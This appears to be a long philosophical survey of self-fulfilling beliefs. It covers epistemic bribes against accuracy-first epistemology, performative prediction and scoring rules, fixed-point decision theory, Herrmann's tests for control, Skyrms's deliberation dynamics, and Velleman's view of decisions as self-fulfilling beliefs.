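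The case is a problem for accuracy-first epistemology, which holds that accuracy is the fundamental good for credences and that we should follow rules such as coherence and Bayes' rule because they are good means to it. Its proponents use epistemic decision theory, which treats credences as options and accuracy as their utility. If rational belief maximises expected accuracy, it seems that Emily should take the bribe. Greaves took this to show a mismatch between the theory and our ordinary notion of rational belief. Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Konek and Levinstein note in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* that this bribe is worth taking only on some measures of accuracy, but that for any measure one can design a bribe that is worth taking.

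### Judging a belief by its fit

Konek and Levinstein defend accuracy-first epistemology by distinguishing the effects of adopting certain credences from how well the resulting credences fit the world, the same distinction Campbell-Moore used against Caie. They illustrate it with Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If he buys margarine when both the list and the detective's record say butter, his mistake is in what he bought and hers is in what she wrote. A detective who slipped butter into the basket would make her record correct, but that would not be good detective work.

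On this view, Emily should have the credences that she estimates fit the world best. If she believes her eyes, she rates her own credences as the most accurate available. If she has taken the bribe, she should still be able to tell from her evidence that the most accurate credences would be 1 for all eleven children. Adopting those credences would be a bad move, because the ten would then start tossing coins and her expected penalty would be 5. But they describe the garden as it is when she is bribed better than her own credences do. Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe may be the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy, but that it leaves her with irrational beliefs.

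This gives the right verdict, but the verdict doesn't follow from accuracy alone. Under the Brier score, any coherent set of credences has the lowest expected penalty when the expectation is calculated with those same credences. An Emily who is certain that no child is there would therefore rate her own credences best if she calculated this way. To prevent this, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that an agent who knows the chances should use them to estimate accuracy, even where her credences differ from them. They defend the principle on grounds of accuracy, but admit that it isn't fully general, since there can be bribes for having false beliefs about the chances themselves. In the Imps case, the bribed Emily's evidence shows that she is mistaken.

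Carr agrees that Emily's beliefs should follow her evidence, but denies that the calculation behind this verdict measures expected accuracy in any familiar sense. Suppose Emily believes what she sees and assesses the bribed credences for fit with the garden as it is. The child is there and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out, so the bribed credences get an expected penalty of 1 + 10 × 0.5 = 6. But Emily would never incur that penalty, because if she had those credences, all ten children would come out and her penalty would be 1. Practical decision theory takes the effects of options into account. A person who ignored them would never turn on the oven, since leaving it off saves gas whether she eats tonight or goes hungry.

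Carr therefore thinks that accuracy-first epistemologists have to choose. They can use the ordinary notion of expected accuracy, which counts the effects of belief, and give up Bayes' rule and coherence in cases like these. Caie took this route with his self-referential sentence. Or they can keep the rules and stop treating them as means to accuracy. Carr prefers the second option, but says that someone then has to explain why we should follow a rule that maximises this other quantity.

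Marxen, in *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, makes the same point against Konek and Levinstein. They say that the value of credences doesn't come from their effects, and infer that the effects are irrelevant to which credences one should have. He replies with the example of a car trader choosing between a new car and a used one with the same market value. She knows that the new car will lose more of its value once she buys it. A car's value doesn't come from how it got its price, but she should obviously take the loss into account. The comparison works well if rational belief is a way of acquiring accuracy, as Konek and Levinstein's opening description of accuracy-first epistemology suggests. It is much weaker if accuracy is only a standard for assessing beliefs. Carr's second option avoids the objection, but gives up the explanation that made the accuracy argument attractive.

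### Counting everything Emily would get wrong

Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue in *Accuracy and the Imps* that the bribe isn't a good deal even by the standard of accuracy. The table above scores eleven simple propositions, but a coherent Emily also has credences in their combinations. One combination is that the child on the grass and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. If Emily believes her eyes, her credence in this is 0.5, which is its chance. If she takes the bribe, she is certain that it is false, but it is true. Other combinations favour the bribe. For example, taking it raises her credence that the first two summerhouse children will both come out from 0.25 to 1, and they do both come out.

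Each of the eleven children could be outside or not, which gives 2,048 possibilities, and every set of these possibilities is a proposition. The bribed Emily is certain that all the children are outside except the one on the grass, when in fact all eleven are outside. Half of all propositions include exactly one of these two possibilities, and she is completely wrong about each of those propositions. Her average penalty across all propositions is 0.5, the worst a coherent agent can get. If she believed her eyes, it would be just under 0.25. Joyce and Weatherson prove that the bribed credences also do worse under a wide range of other scoring rules.

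They give an independent reason to score combinations. Ankita forecasts a single storm this week, with probability 0.75 on Wednesday and 0.25 on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain at all. The storm comes on Thursday. Scoring each day separately gives Ankita a penalty of 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 and Bojan a penalty of 1, although she was right that there would be a storm and he was wrong.

That is a persuasive reason to score more than a few salient propositions, but a weaker reason to give equal weight to all 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions about the garden, nearly all of which are too long for anyone to consider. If the simple propositions had enough extra weight, taking the bribe would again improve the agent's score. Joyce and Weatherson would answer that preferring simple propositions is practical and has nothing to do with epistemic merit.

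Joyce and Weatherson also acknowledge that their argument does not rule out every bribe. Suppose Ankita has credence 0.9 in one proposition and 0.5 in another, and knows that these are the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition will become certain, and she can believe it with credence 1. Her expected penalty on those two propositions then falls from 0.34 to about 0.09. Joyce and Weatherson don't claim to have a full reply. They question whether accepting such an offer is conceptually possible, and suggest that epistemic rationality requires credences that constitute being accurate rather than cause it. This suggestion is close to judging credences by their fit, and the same objections apply.

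*Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, a 2022 post by Wolfgang Schwarz, is also about what accepting the bribe would involve. Schwarz compares Emily with a man in an example by David Christensen. The man has a device that finds a belief about fish on which he and an expert disagree, and replaces his belief with the expert's. Schwarz asks why using the device seems fine, even if improving his beliefs this way means losing a few true ones, while Emily's exchange doesn't.

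The usual answer is that Emily's beliefs affect whether they are true and the fish beliefs don't. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, because the problem is the state Emily would end up in. If she still had the visual experience of a child, trusted her eyes and was certain that no child was there, her beliefs wouldn't fit her experience, which would be irrational whatever the summerhouse children did. If the bribe also made her believe she had taken a drug that causes hallucinations of children, her beliefs would be consistent, but she would have no evidence of any drug. Schwarz is less sure about this version, and suggests that beliefs about whether one's senses work are too important to trade for true beliefs about who will come out to play.

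Schwarz shows that "credence 0 that there is a child" is an incomplete description of a mind, and that both obvious ways of completing it leave Emily with a belief her evidence doesn't support. This doesn't show that epistemic bribes are impossible. But if he is right, accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, and accuracy-first epistemology fails even if it ignores the effects of belief. The settlement claim is compatible with this, since it allows evidence to matter as well as accuracy.

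### Self-fulfilling beliefs in ordinary life

The Emily case involves mind-reading children, and intuitions about such strange cases are easy to distrust. Richard Pettigrew, who accepts that the effects of adopting a credence count when we evaluate it, explains our reaction to Emily as a side effect of a good habit. On his account, we check whether a belief fits the evidence because this is much easier than computing expected accuracy and gives the same answer except in bizarre cases. We then rely on this check even where it gives the wrong answer.

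Marxen replies with more ordinary cases. In one, Sony has to do some unpleasant preparation for a course on mathematical proofs. The course will go well if he does it, but if he becomes too pessimistic, he won't be able to face the preparation and will do badly. His past record gives him an even chance of avoiding this pessimism, so a credence of 0.5 that he will do badly seems right. Its Brier penalty is 0.25 whatever happens. But if he became certain that he would do badly, he would almost certainly skip the preparation and turn out to be correct, with a penalty close to 0. So a theory that assesses each credence by supposing that he adopts it requires him to prefer being certain that he will do badly.

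Similar cases are easy to find. A basketball player who makes about 30 per cent of her shots from the corner changes her technique whenever she is sure she will miss, and so misses. A teacher who was certain he would miss tomorrow's class would email his students to say so, and then have no reason to turn up. Certainty would also spread to related propositions, such as that Sony's grades will suffer and his parents will be annoyed. Marxen concludes that if these theories were correct, the habit of following the evidence would mislead us so often that Pettigrew could no longer call it a good habit.

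Sony's pessimism is itself a high credence that he will do badly. If he could see that his credence was 0.5 and would stay there, he should expect to do the preparation, and his credence that he will do badly should fall. A credence of 0.5 therefore makes sense only if he might still become pessimistic later. If he might, the case still supports the objection, which requires only that his evidence support a particular credence and that self-fulfilling certainty be more accurate.

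In a 2018 reply to Greaves, Joyce proposed a further test: a more accurate alternative counts against a credal state only if the alternative is ratifiable, meaning that nothing else would look more accurate to the agent once she had adopted it. The bribed credences fail this test. If Emily had them, credences of 1 for all eleven children would look more accurate, so she couldn't rely on them. They therefore give her no reason to stop believing what she sees. But Marxen points out that Sony's near-certainty passes the test. If he had it, he would almost certainly skip the preparation and do badly, so he would have no reason to change his mind.

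Sony's case also raises a difficulty for Konek and Levinstein. They can say that if his credence is 0.5, he has no reason to become certain of failure. But if he were already certain, and knew how that would affect him, his certainty would fit the world very well. Assessing credences by their fit doesn't determine which of the two states he should be in.

### Can any of the replies settle Leap?

Bob has the same difficulty with every credence from 0 to 1. If his credence is 0.3, his chance is 0.3, and a credence of *y* has an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − *y*)² + 0.7*y*², which is lowest when *y* is 0.3. Konek and Levinstein show that Bob will approve of whatever credence he has. Their theory therefore permits every credence if it assesses credences as states. If it assesses them as acts, it permits only 0 and 1, which are still the best options.

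The other replies don't settle what Bob should believe either. Counting combinations of propositions doesn't help, because "Bob clears the chasm" combines only with its own negation, and the average penalty is still lowest at 0 and 1. Schwarz's diagnosis doesn't apply, because none of the possible credences conflicts with what Bob sees. In Joyce's theory every credence is ratifiable, so the higher expected accuracy of 0 and 1 counts against all the others, but 0 and 1 remain tied.

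Carr thinks it is a mistake to exclude credences between 0 and 1. In her version, a reliable yoga teacher tells a student that her chance of doing a handstand will equal her credence that she will do it. Before hearing this, the student had credence 0.5 that she would succeed, supposing the teacher's claim was true, so by Bayes' rule her credence should now be 0.5. Carr gives three reasons to think the student's evidence permits this. The student might have good evidence, perhaps from a brain scan, that she is the kind of person who will remain uncertain. The teacher's claim is symmetrical between success and failure, and so is a credence of 0.5. And it would be odd if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

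These are good reasons to permit 0.5, but they don't make it the only permissible credence. A second student who started with credence 0.9 on the same supposition would have credence 0.9 after hearing the teacher, and her credence would also match her chance. Updating by Bayes' rule just carries over the credence she already had on that supposition. A brain scan can do more, because it gives her information about herself. If it shows that she will have credence 0.7, it also shows that her chance will be 0.7. But it supports 0.7 only by predicting that she will have that credence, so if she ends up with a different one, the prediction was false and the support disappears. Rabinowicz's opponents made a similar complaint about predicting one's own choices.

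Carr considers measuring a credence by its distance from the chance instead of from the truth, but rejects this as a general account. In Leap that distance is always 0, so every credence would be equally good. In Carr's counterexample, the student's chance of success will be 0.5 above or below whatever credence she adopts, unless she adopts exactly 0.79, in which case her chance will be 0.79. Only 0.79 matches the chance, but Carr denies that the student's evidence supports success to that degree, since the number is special only because of how adopting it would affect her chance.

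Her example suggests that a credence can be the only fixed point and still lack evidential support. An agent who knows her own credence seems unable to settle on any other, because she would then know that her chance was different and would have reason to move. But this shows only that the fixed point is stable, and stability is the only standard left when evidence about the world can no longer be separated from the effects of believing it. Bob can't use even that standard to choose, because all his credences are stable.

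### Forecasts that change their outcomes

The same problem arises for anyone who publishes forecasts. A bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of the problem in *Performative Prediction*, a machine learning paper. They distinguish two aims for a model whose predictions affect the data. A performatively optimal model has the lowest expected error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. A performatively stable model has the lowest expected error of any model on the data it produces, with those data held fixed. This distinction closely parallels the one between credences as acts and credences as states.

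Ruth's original case shows how far apart the two can be. Her stable credence of 0.75 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875. With credence *c*, her chance was 0.3 + 0.6*c*, so her expected penalty is

(0.3 + 0.6*c*)(1 − *c*)² + (0.7 − 0.6*c*)*c*² = 0.3 − 0.2*c*².

This is lowest, at 0.1, when *c* is 1. A forecaster who wanted the best score would therefore announce that Ruth is certain to clear the ditch, knowing that her chance would then be 0.9. This assumes that Ruth believes the forecast. Like Emily, the forecaster gives up correctness for a better score, but the forecast concerns only one proposition.

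Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the error measure is well behaved and the predictions don't affect the data too strongly. In Ruth's case, retraining means replacing each forecast with the chance it produced. If her first forecast is 0.5, the next ones are 0.6, 0.66, 0.696 and so on, and each step removes two-fifths of the remaining distance to 0.75. In Leap, the first forecast would never change. Greaves also has a version of the promotion case in which Alice's chance of promotion is 1 minus her credence that she will get it. There a forecast of 0.8 would produce a chance of 0.2, and a forecast of 0.2 would produce a chance of 0.8, so retraining would alternate between the two forever, even though 0.5 is a fixed point.

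Changing to another strictly proper scoring rule generally doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Under such a rule, of which the Brier score is one example, a forecaster who can't affect the outcome gets her best expected score only by reporting her real credence. *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2023), shows that when the forecast does affect the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally doesn't match what the forecaster believes once she has made it. In their simulations of a simple setting, the error was often more than 5 to 10 per cent.

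For two possible outcomes, they prove that there is a remedy if the forecast has only a limited influence. Some strictly proper rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a fixed point. A rule with an exponential reward shows how this can work. Suppose that a forecaster who reports *c* receives

- e^(*kc*) × (1/*k* + 1 − *c*) if the event happens;
- e^(*kc*) × (1/*k* − *c*) if it doesn't.

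If the chance is fixed at *q*, the forecaster's expected reward is e^(*kc*) × (1/*k* + *q* − *c*), which is highest when *c* = *q*, so the rule is strictly proper. If the chance is Ruth's 0.3 + 0.6*c*, the best report is 0.75 + 1.5/*k* for any *k* of at least 6. With *k* = 30, she reports 0.8 and Ruth's chance is 0.78. With *k* = 300, she reports 0.755 and the chance is 0.753. A larger *k* brings the report closer to the chance because it increases the reward lost by misreporting relative to the reward gained by moving the outcome.

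Such a rule would be awkward to use. With *k* = 30, a small misreport lowers the expected score about 26 billion times as much near 0.9 as near 0.1, so a forecaster who thinks the event unlikely has almost no incentive to report accurately. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the remedy fails for more than two outcomes. With two outcomes, a forecast is a single number that can move only up or down, but with three or more it can move in many directions, and no scoring rule can penalize misreports heavily enough in all of them. However, they find that forecasters who aim for performative stability instead of the best expected score do report fixed points.

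Even the remedy for two outcomes doesn't help Bob. In Leap, the exponential rule gives an expected reward of e^(*kc*)/*k*, which is highest when his credence *c* in success is 1. If we apply the rule to the proposition that he will fail, the expected reward is highest when his credence in success is 0. Under every strictly proper rule, the expected score of a credence that matches the chance is a strictly convex function of that credence, so it is highest at 0, at 1, or at both, depending on the rule. Bob has an obvious reason to prefer certainty of success, since he wants to reach the other side, but that reason comes from his utilities.

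## Is choosing an action a matter of choosing a belief that makes itself true?

In Leap, neither evidence nor accuracy determines which of his self-fulfilling credences Bob should have. Reaber calls this "the fixed point selection problem" in *Rational Feedback*. Bob's wish to reach the other side could settle it. If he is going to jump, he might as well believe that he will make it.

### Fixed-point decision theory

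Abram Demski has described a decision theory that gives utilities this role. Scott Garrabrant, who contributed many of the ideas, named it FixDT, short for "fixed-point decision theory".

An ordinary Bayesian starts with a probability distribution. A FixDT agent starts with a function *b*, which takes any distribution *p* and returns the distribution that the agent thinks would be right if it held *p*. If the agent thinks its opinions make no difference to the world, *b* returns the same distribution every time and works like an ordinary prior. The agent then settles on a distribution by two rules:

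1. it must choose a fixed point, which is a *p* for which *b*(*p*) = *p*;
2. among the fixed points, it must choose one with the highest expected utility.

Ruth's only fixed point at the ditch was 0.75, so she doesn't need the second rule. She would be better off certain of success, but the first rule forbids this because *b*(1) is 0.9, not 1. In Leap, *b*(*x*) = *x*, so every credence satisfies the first rule. If clearing the chasm is worth 10 to Bob and falling is worth −20, a credence of *x* has an expected utility of 10*x* − 20(1 − *x*) = 30*x* − 20. This is highest when *x* is 1, so under FixDT Bob should be certain that he will succeed.

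Reaber bases an argument for the first rule on David Lewis's Principal Principle, according to which someone who knows the chance of a proposition should have a credence equal to it. An agent who knows her own credence in a proposition, and how the proposition's chance depends on that credence, also knows the chance. If her credence isn't a fixed point, it differs from the chance, and she knowingly violates the principle. Reaber adds that getting close is not good enough, since it makes no sense to have one credence while knowing that the chance is slightly different.

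An agent can't follow the first rule if there is no fixed point. The sentence C is true exactly when the agent's credence in it is below 1/2, so an accurate *b* would return 1 for any credence below 1/2 and 0 for any other, and would have no fixed point. Demski therefore requires *b* to be continuous, which guarantees one. With a single proposition, *b*(0) is at least 0 and *b*(1) is at most 1, so the graph of *b* starts on or above the diagonal line where *b*(*x*) = *x* and ends on or below it. Since the graph has no gaps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many propositions. For C, *b* could return 1 up to a credence of 0.499 and then fall steadily to 0 at 0.501, which gives a fixed point at 1/2.

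This *b* is wrong about C between 0.499 and 0.501. Demski defends the requirement on the grounds that *b* represents how the agent forms its beliefs, and that continuity is a limit on its self-knowledge. Logical induction excludes traders whose orders jump with the price for a similar reason. Reaber defends the requirement differently, drawing on Herbert Simon's work on election forecasts. Anyone who reads another person's credence cannot distinguish values that are close enough together, so the chance of an outcome that depends on the reading varies continuously with the credence. But this defence only helps an agent who is sure that the reader is imprecise.

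### Actions as self-fulfilling beliefs

An agent that has chosen its beliefs would normally still have to choose an action. Demski removes this second choice by wiring the agent's actuators to its beliefs. For example, a robot's motor might run whenever the robot is confident enough that the motor will run. If there is one fixed point where the motor runs and another where it doesn't, the robot starts the motor by choosing the first. The robot doesn't need a list of possible actions, because an action is an event that depends on its probabilities. This suits an agent like Emmy, who has no well-defined output channel.

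The robot still has to learn which events depend on its probabilities. One of Demski's readers suggested a case like this. A robot has two arms, and each goes up or down every minute. The robot controls one arm, and the other moves at random, with a 50% chance of going up. The robot gives equal probability to each arm being the one it controls. That arm always goes up if the robot's credence that it will is at least 0.6, and never does if the credence is at most 0.4. Between those values, the chance rises steadily from 0 to 1. The robot wants both arms to go up.

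If its credence that the left arm will go up is at least 0.6, *b* returns ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. So 0.75 is a fixed point, and the same is true for the right arm. The other fixed points are 0.5 and 0.25, so the robot chooses 0.75 for both arms. If it controls the left arm, that arm goes up every time, and the first time the right arm goes down, the robot learns that it doesn't control the right arm. Its fixed points for the left arm are now 0, ½ and 1, and it chooses 1. If it had started with credence ½ for both arms, it would have learned nothing, because both hypotheses would have predicted two fair coins.

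This works because the useful fixed points attract. A fixed point attracts if nearby credences produce chances closer to it, and repels if they produce chances further from it. Here 1 attracts, since a credence of 0.9 produces a chance of 1, and 0.5 repels, since a credence of 0.55 produces a chance of 0.75.

Now suppose an engineer rewires the arm so that its chance of going up is 1/2 for any credence from 0.1 to 0.9. The chance rises steadily from 1/2 to 1 as the credence goes from 0.9 to 1, and falls steadily from 1/2 to 0 as the credence goes from 0.1 to 0. The robot could still raise the arm by being certain that it will go up, but 1 is now a repelling fixed point and 1/2 is an attracting one. If the robot is only 99 per cent sure that it controls the arm, *b*(1) is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × ½ = 0.995, so 1 is no longer a fixed point. *b*(0.995) is about 0.970, *b*(0.970) is about 0.85, and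 *b*(0.85) is 0.5. The only fixed point is 1/2, where the arm has the same chance of going up whether or not the robot controls it, so no observation will ever remove the last 1 per cent of doubt.

The difficulty is that an agent observes events but not their probabilities. Demski illustrates this with a true hypothesis that has a good and a bad fixed point, and a false hypothesis that moves every credence halfway towards the bad fixed point. If the false hypothesis has enough weight, the agent's overall *b* no longer has the good fixed point, and the agent settles on the bad one. Both hypotheses make the same predictions there, so the false hypothesis never loses weight.

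Demski also considers whether an agent could bias its beliefs towards success, an idea from a theory of behaviour called active inference. He imagines a news network that publishes honest forecasts of bank runs. Each week there are about 5 per cent more runs than it forecast, so it keeps raising its forecasts, which causes more runs. Its executives tell the reporters to cut every forecast by 10 per cent. This may prevent some runs, but Demski doubts that the published numbers are still probabilities. Viewers may also learn to add the 10 per cent back.

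Readers disagreed with Demski that the trouble with repelling fixed points is a defect. One saw nothing wrong with an agent that can use only attracting ones. Another compared the repelling ones to a bizarre ritual that would bring about utopia. No agent would ever discover the ritual, and nobody thinks that is a flaw in a theory of learning. The same reader thought an agent could find a repelling point by exploring around it, since there must be a fixed point between credences that push outwards on every side.

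Demski accepted much of the comparison but replied that an agent obeying the first rule can try only the fixed points it already believes in, so it can't confirm one that its *b* leaves out. The reader answered that a hypothesis that wrongly ruled out a fixed point would lose weight if the agent ever held that credence. That is true, but the rewired robot never holds that credence. The comparison with the ritual is also too generous, because nobody has reason to expect the ritual to work, whereas a robot should be able to find out that it can move its own arm. Demski thinks FixDT should make that possible.

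### How an agent can tell what it controls

The robot started with hypotheses about what it controls. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, instead tries to detect control in an agent's ordinary credences and desires. Decision theories usually take the list of options from whoever describes the problem. Herrmann objects that if an agent sees herself as part of nature, her model of the world should include her view of what she can do.

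His test is whether Ruth's probabilities follow her desires. If she controls whether she jumps, learning something that makes jumping more desirable should raise her probability that she will jump. Learning that her crops need rain makes rain more desirable to her but doesn't raise her probability of rain.

To state this exactly, take a set of alternatives, exactly one of which will come true. Let *E* be some evidence, and let L(*E*) be the proposition that the agent learns *E*. U(*A* | *E*) is the desirability of *A* given *E*, meaning the expected utility of the world given that both are true. The set satisfies strong desirability tracking if, for each alternative *A*, there is some *E* the agent might learn such that:

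1. U(*A* | *E*) is greater than U(*B* | *E*) for every other alternative *B*;
2. P(*A* | L(*E*)) = 1.

In addition, whenever evidence she might learn satisfies the first condition for some alternative, it must also satisfy the second.

In Herrmann's example of full control, the titan Hyperion will fight the young god Apollo unless he learns that Apollo's sister Artemis will help her brother. He plans to ask Phoebe, a prophet who is always right but may ignore him. Suppose he thinks that Artemis will help with probability 0.5 and that Phoebe will answer with probability 0.6, whatever Artemis does. He will hold back only if Phoebe tells him that Artemis will help, so his credence that he will hold back is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If he learns that Artemis will help, that credence becomes 1.

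Hyperion fights by default, so the "evidence" that goes with fighting is the absence of any news. Herrmann can't use the news that Artemis will stay away, because if Artemis stays away, Hyperion fights whether or not he hears about it. Holding back while Artemis stays away then has probability 0, so its desirability is undefined.

This example also shows one way an act-credence of 0.7 could be right. Hyperion is 70 per cent confident that he will fight because he knows how he would respond to each thing he might learn, but is uncertain which he will learn.

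Sometimes an agent can only try to bring something about. For these cases, Herrmann defines weak desirability tracking, which replaces the second condition with two others:

- P(*A* | L(*E*)) is greater than P(*A* | *E*);
- P(*B* | L(*E*)) is no greater than P(*B* | *E*) for every other alternative *B*.

Suppose a footballer wants to send a penalty to the side away from the goalkeeper's dive. Without information, she is equally likely to send it left or right. If a teammate tells her which way the keeper will dive, she sends the ball to the other side with probability 0.9. She thinks there is an even chance that the teammate will tell her. Given that the keeper will dive right, the probability that the ball goes left is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. Given that she learns the keeper will dive right, it is 0.9.

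Comparing these two probabilities separates control from ordinary correlation. Dark clouds make rain more probable, but rain is no more probable given that the clouds are dark and Ruth learns this than it is given the dark clouds alone. The last condition matters when there are three or more alternatives. Without it, the best alternative could gain a little probability while the second best lost a lot to the worst, leaving the agent worse off overall.

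As stated, the weak condition is slightly too strict. Suppose the footballer sends the ball left 90 per cent of the time unless someone tells her that the keeper will dive left. If someone tells her instead that he will dive right, she still sends it left with probability 0.9, so she fails the test even though she has some control over the ball.

Herrmann leaves open whether passing his tests is enough for control, but it does not seem to be. Suppose a boy's mother always finds out which present he would like most and buys it. If he learns something that makes a toy train more desirable than a toy bear, getting the train becomes certain, but his mother decides. Herrmann considers requiring the alternatives to be independent of the past, but thinks this is too restrictive. He also considers replacing conditional probabilities with causal ones, but that wouldn't obviously rule out this case,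 since the boy's preferences do cause his mother to buy the present.

On Herrmann's account, control is a pattern in Hyperion's uncertainty about which possible world he is in. It isn't a feature of any one world, since in each he either fights or doesn't. Utilities therefore help determine whether an agent regards itself as choosing at all, while in FixDT they determine which belief it should choose.

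### Deliberation in small steps

In FixDT, the agent compares all the fixed points and picks the best. In a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, she instead reaches a fixed point gradually. She starts in what Skyrms calls a state of indecision, with some credence that she will take each of her options. She calculates the options' expected utilities, becomes more confident that she will take the better ones, and calculates again. Pacuit explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning* that she needs to recalculate because deliberation can itself produce relevant information.

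The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* uses one version of this process. The status quo is the average expected utility of the options, weighted by the agent's current credence that she will choose each one. If an option's expected utility is higher than the status quo, the agent adds the difference to her credence in that option, then rescales all her credences so they add up to 1.

The example of the man who must avoid Death in Damascus or Aleppo shows how this works. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.8, then Aleppo is worth 0.26, Damascus 0.74 and the status quo 0.356. Damascus is worth 0.384 more than the status quo, so he adds 0.384 to his credence of 0.2 in Damascus. He then rescales so that his credences sum to 1, which gives about 0.42 for Damascus and 0.58 for Aleppo. His credence in Aleppo falls to about 0.54 at the next step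 and approaches 1/2 as he continues. At 1/2 the two cities are equally good and he is in a deliberational equilibrium, a state that further deliberation doesn't change.

Pacuit explains that the equilibria are the same for any rule that "seeks the good", meaning that it raises an act's probability only if the act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of such acts if there are any. Skyrms also applied the model to games. *Dynamic Deliberation* reports his result that if the players all know one another's starting credences and rules, they are at a deliberational equilibrium exactly when their acts form a Nash equilibrium.

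But the starting credences can determine which equilibrium an agent reaches. Suppose Ruth is meeting a friend at a café or a station, and he has gone to the place he predicted she would choose. Like Death, he is right 90 per cent of the time. Meeting at the café is worth 1, meeting at the station 0.6, and missing each other 0. If Ruth starts with credence 0.2 that she will go to the café, going there has an expected value of 0.26 and going to the station 0.44, so she becomes more confident that she will go to the station. She ends up almost certain of it, and going to the station is then worth about 0.54. If she had been certain of going to the café, going there would have been worth 0.9.

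Under FixDT, Ruth would choose the café, because the theory compares the equilibria with each other. In Skyrms's model, she responds only to how good the options look given her current beliefs. She never adopts a belief because of the good it would do, so the model is less open to the charge of wishful thinking, but it also leaves her at the station.

### Epistemic freedom and the open future

David Velleman argued in the 1980s that a decision is a belief that makes itself true. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this view with the example of Tamsin, who is deciding whether to go to bed or stay up reading and has some motivation to do each. Velleman thinks agents also have a standing desire to know what they are doing, which motivates them to do what they expect to do. If Tamsin comes to believe she will stay up, this extra motivation may be enough to keep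 her up, and likewise if she comes to believe she will go to bed. Her decision is whichever of these beliefs she forms, provided she knows it will make itself true.

Velleman says that Tamsin has epistemic freedom, because she can affirm either of two incompatible claims about her evening without risk of being wrong. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's distinction between this freedom and metaphysical openness. The future is metaphysically open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine it. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how we must describe it to be correct. Velleman thinks we feel free because we mistake epistemic openness for metaphysical openness.

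Epistemic freedom doesn't require ignorance. In one of Velleman's examples, a doctor tells a nurse where she will take a patient. Even if he had conclusive evidence about where she will go, any reasonable prediction he made would come true, because she would treat it as an instruction. But this freedom has limits. If Tamsin knows that someone has glued her to her armchair, she isn't free to believe that she will go to bed.

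James Joyce and Jenann Ismael defend a variant in which Tamsin's decision to go to bed is her belief that she decides to go to bed. The belief constitutes the decision rather than causing it, just as saying "I promise" constitutes making a promise.

In later work, Ismael puts more weight on beliefs that defeat themselves. *The Open Universe* gives the example of someone who goes back and forth all night about a big decision and settles on the cautious option. Her partner says he knew she would, and in a burst of anger she does the opposite. An agent can use any prediction about herself as a reason to do something else. Ismael concludes that an embedded agent can't treat her future as a settled object of knowledge, the way she can treat a landscape as already there before it comes into view.

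Ismael argues that this isn't just ignorance, since better information about the agent's plans would only give the agent more to react to. Ismael uses physics to explain why the past seems different. Because the universe began in a highly ordered state, the present contains detailed traces of the past, and present actions leave traces in the future. An agent's beliefs can therefore affect later events through her actions, but not earlier ones.

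Ismael's argument shows that an agent could overturn a prediction, but not that she will. In Hieronymi's example, the person considering adoption trusted her friend's prediction and did not want to defy it. Ismael recognises that some beliefs help make themselves true, and if Velleman is right, a firm decision is one of them. An agent may therefore be unable to treat her future as settled before she decides, but know what she will do once she has decided.

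### Is an intention a belief?

A tennis player may predict that she will lose a match, or she may decide to lose it. Hieronymi points out that, in one sense, she has the same view of her future in both cases. If a decision is a belief, something other than its content must distinguish it from a prediction.

Velleman holds that a decision is a belief that makes itself true, and that the agent knows this, but Fernandes shows that some ordinary predictions also fit this description. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed. She trusts him, so she believes it, and the belief causes her to go. Without his prediction she would have stayed up. She may know that her belief makes itself true, but she has accepted his word and hasn't decided anything.

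A defender of Velleman could add that a decision must come from the agent's desires. FixDT in effect does this, because the agent picks a fixed point based on its expected utility. But Fernandes replies that a desire doesn't justify a belief. If a belief counts as a decision because of the agent's desires, then epistemic justification no longer explains why decisions feel free.

FixDT also has no way to distinguish what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Ruth decides to jump and expects to get mud on her coat, but she doesn't decide to get muddy. A FixDT agent chooses a complete distribution, which includes both the jump and the mud. People can also intend to do things they doubt they will do. The runner who had kept only 30 per cent of her resolutions could still make another one. Her resolution is to train, so a belief that she will try to train doesn't match what she intends.

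Another objection is that a self-fulfilling belief gives an agent a choice only if the agent can adopt it. Fernandes describes Raamy, who is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim into a river full of crocodiles, he would do it. But he is too frightened to imagine it, so he can't form the belief, and swimming doesn't seem to him like something he is free to do. Fernandes argues that if we assume people can adopt such beliefs at will, we have already assumed that they can decide, and the beliefs explain nothing further.

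This matters less for a robot, since its designer can program it to search for the best fixed point. But that search is a choice, and it isn't a self-fulfilling belief. So FixDT reduces acting to believing, but choosing remains a separate step.

### Is it wishful thinking?

Someone who believes what she would like to be true is usually making a mistake. FixDT is meant to avoid this mistake by allowing only fixed points, so the agent never believes anything that would be false or overconfident according to its own *b*. This works for Ruth, who would benefit from certainty but can't adopt it because it isn't a fixed point.

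Fernandes, following Paul Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya, argues that someone isn't justified in forming a belief just because it would make itself true, even though the belief may be justified once she has it. In a case adapted from Langton, Tamsin's son Carlo is wondering what Santa will bring him. He has always received whatever he believed he would get, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. If he believes he will get a toy bear, he will get one, and the same is true of a toy train. Fernandes thinks that Carlo still isn't justified in forming either belief, even if he knows about his mother's role, because beforehand he has no evidence that he will get a bear rather than a train.

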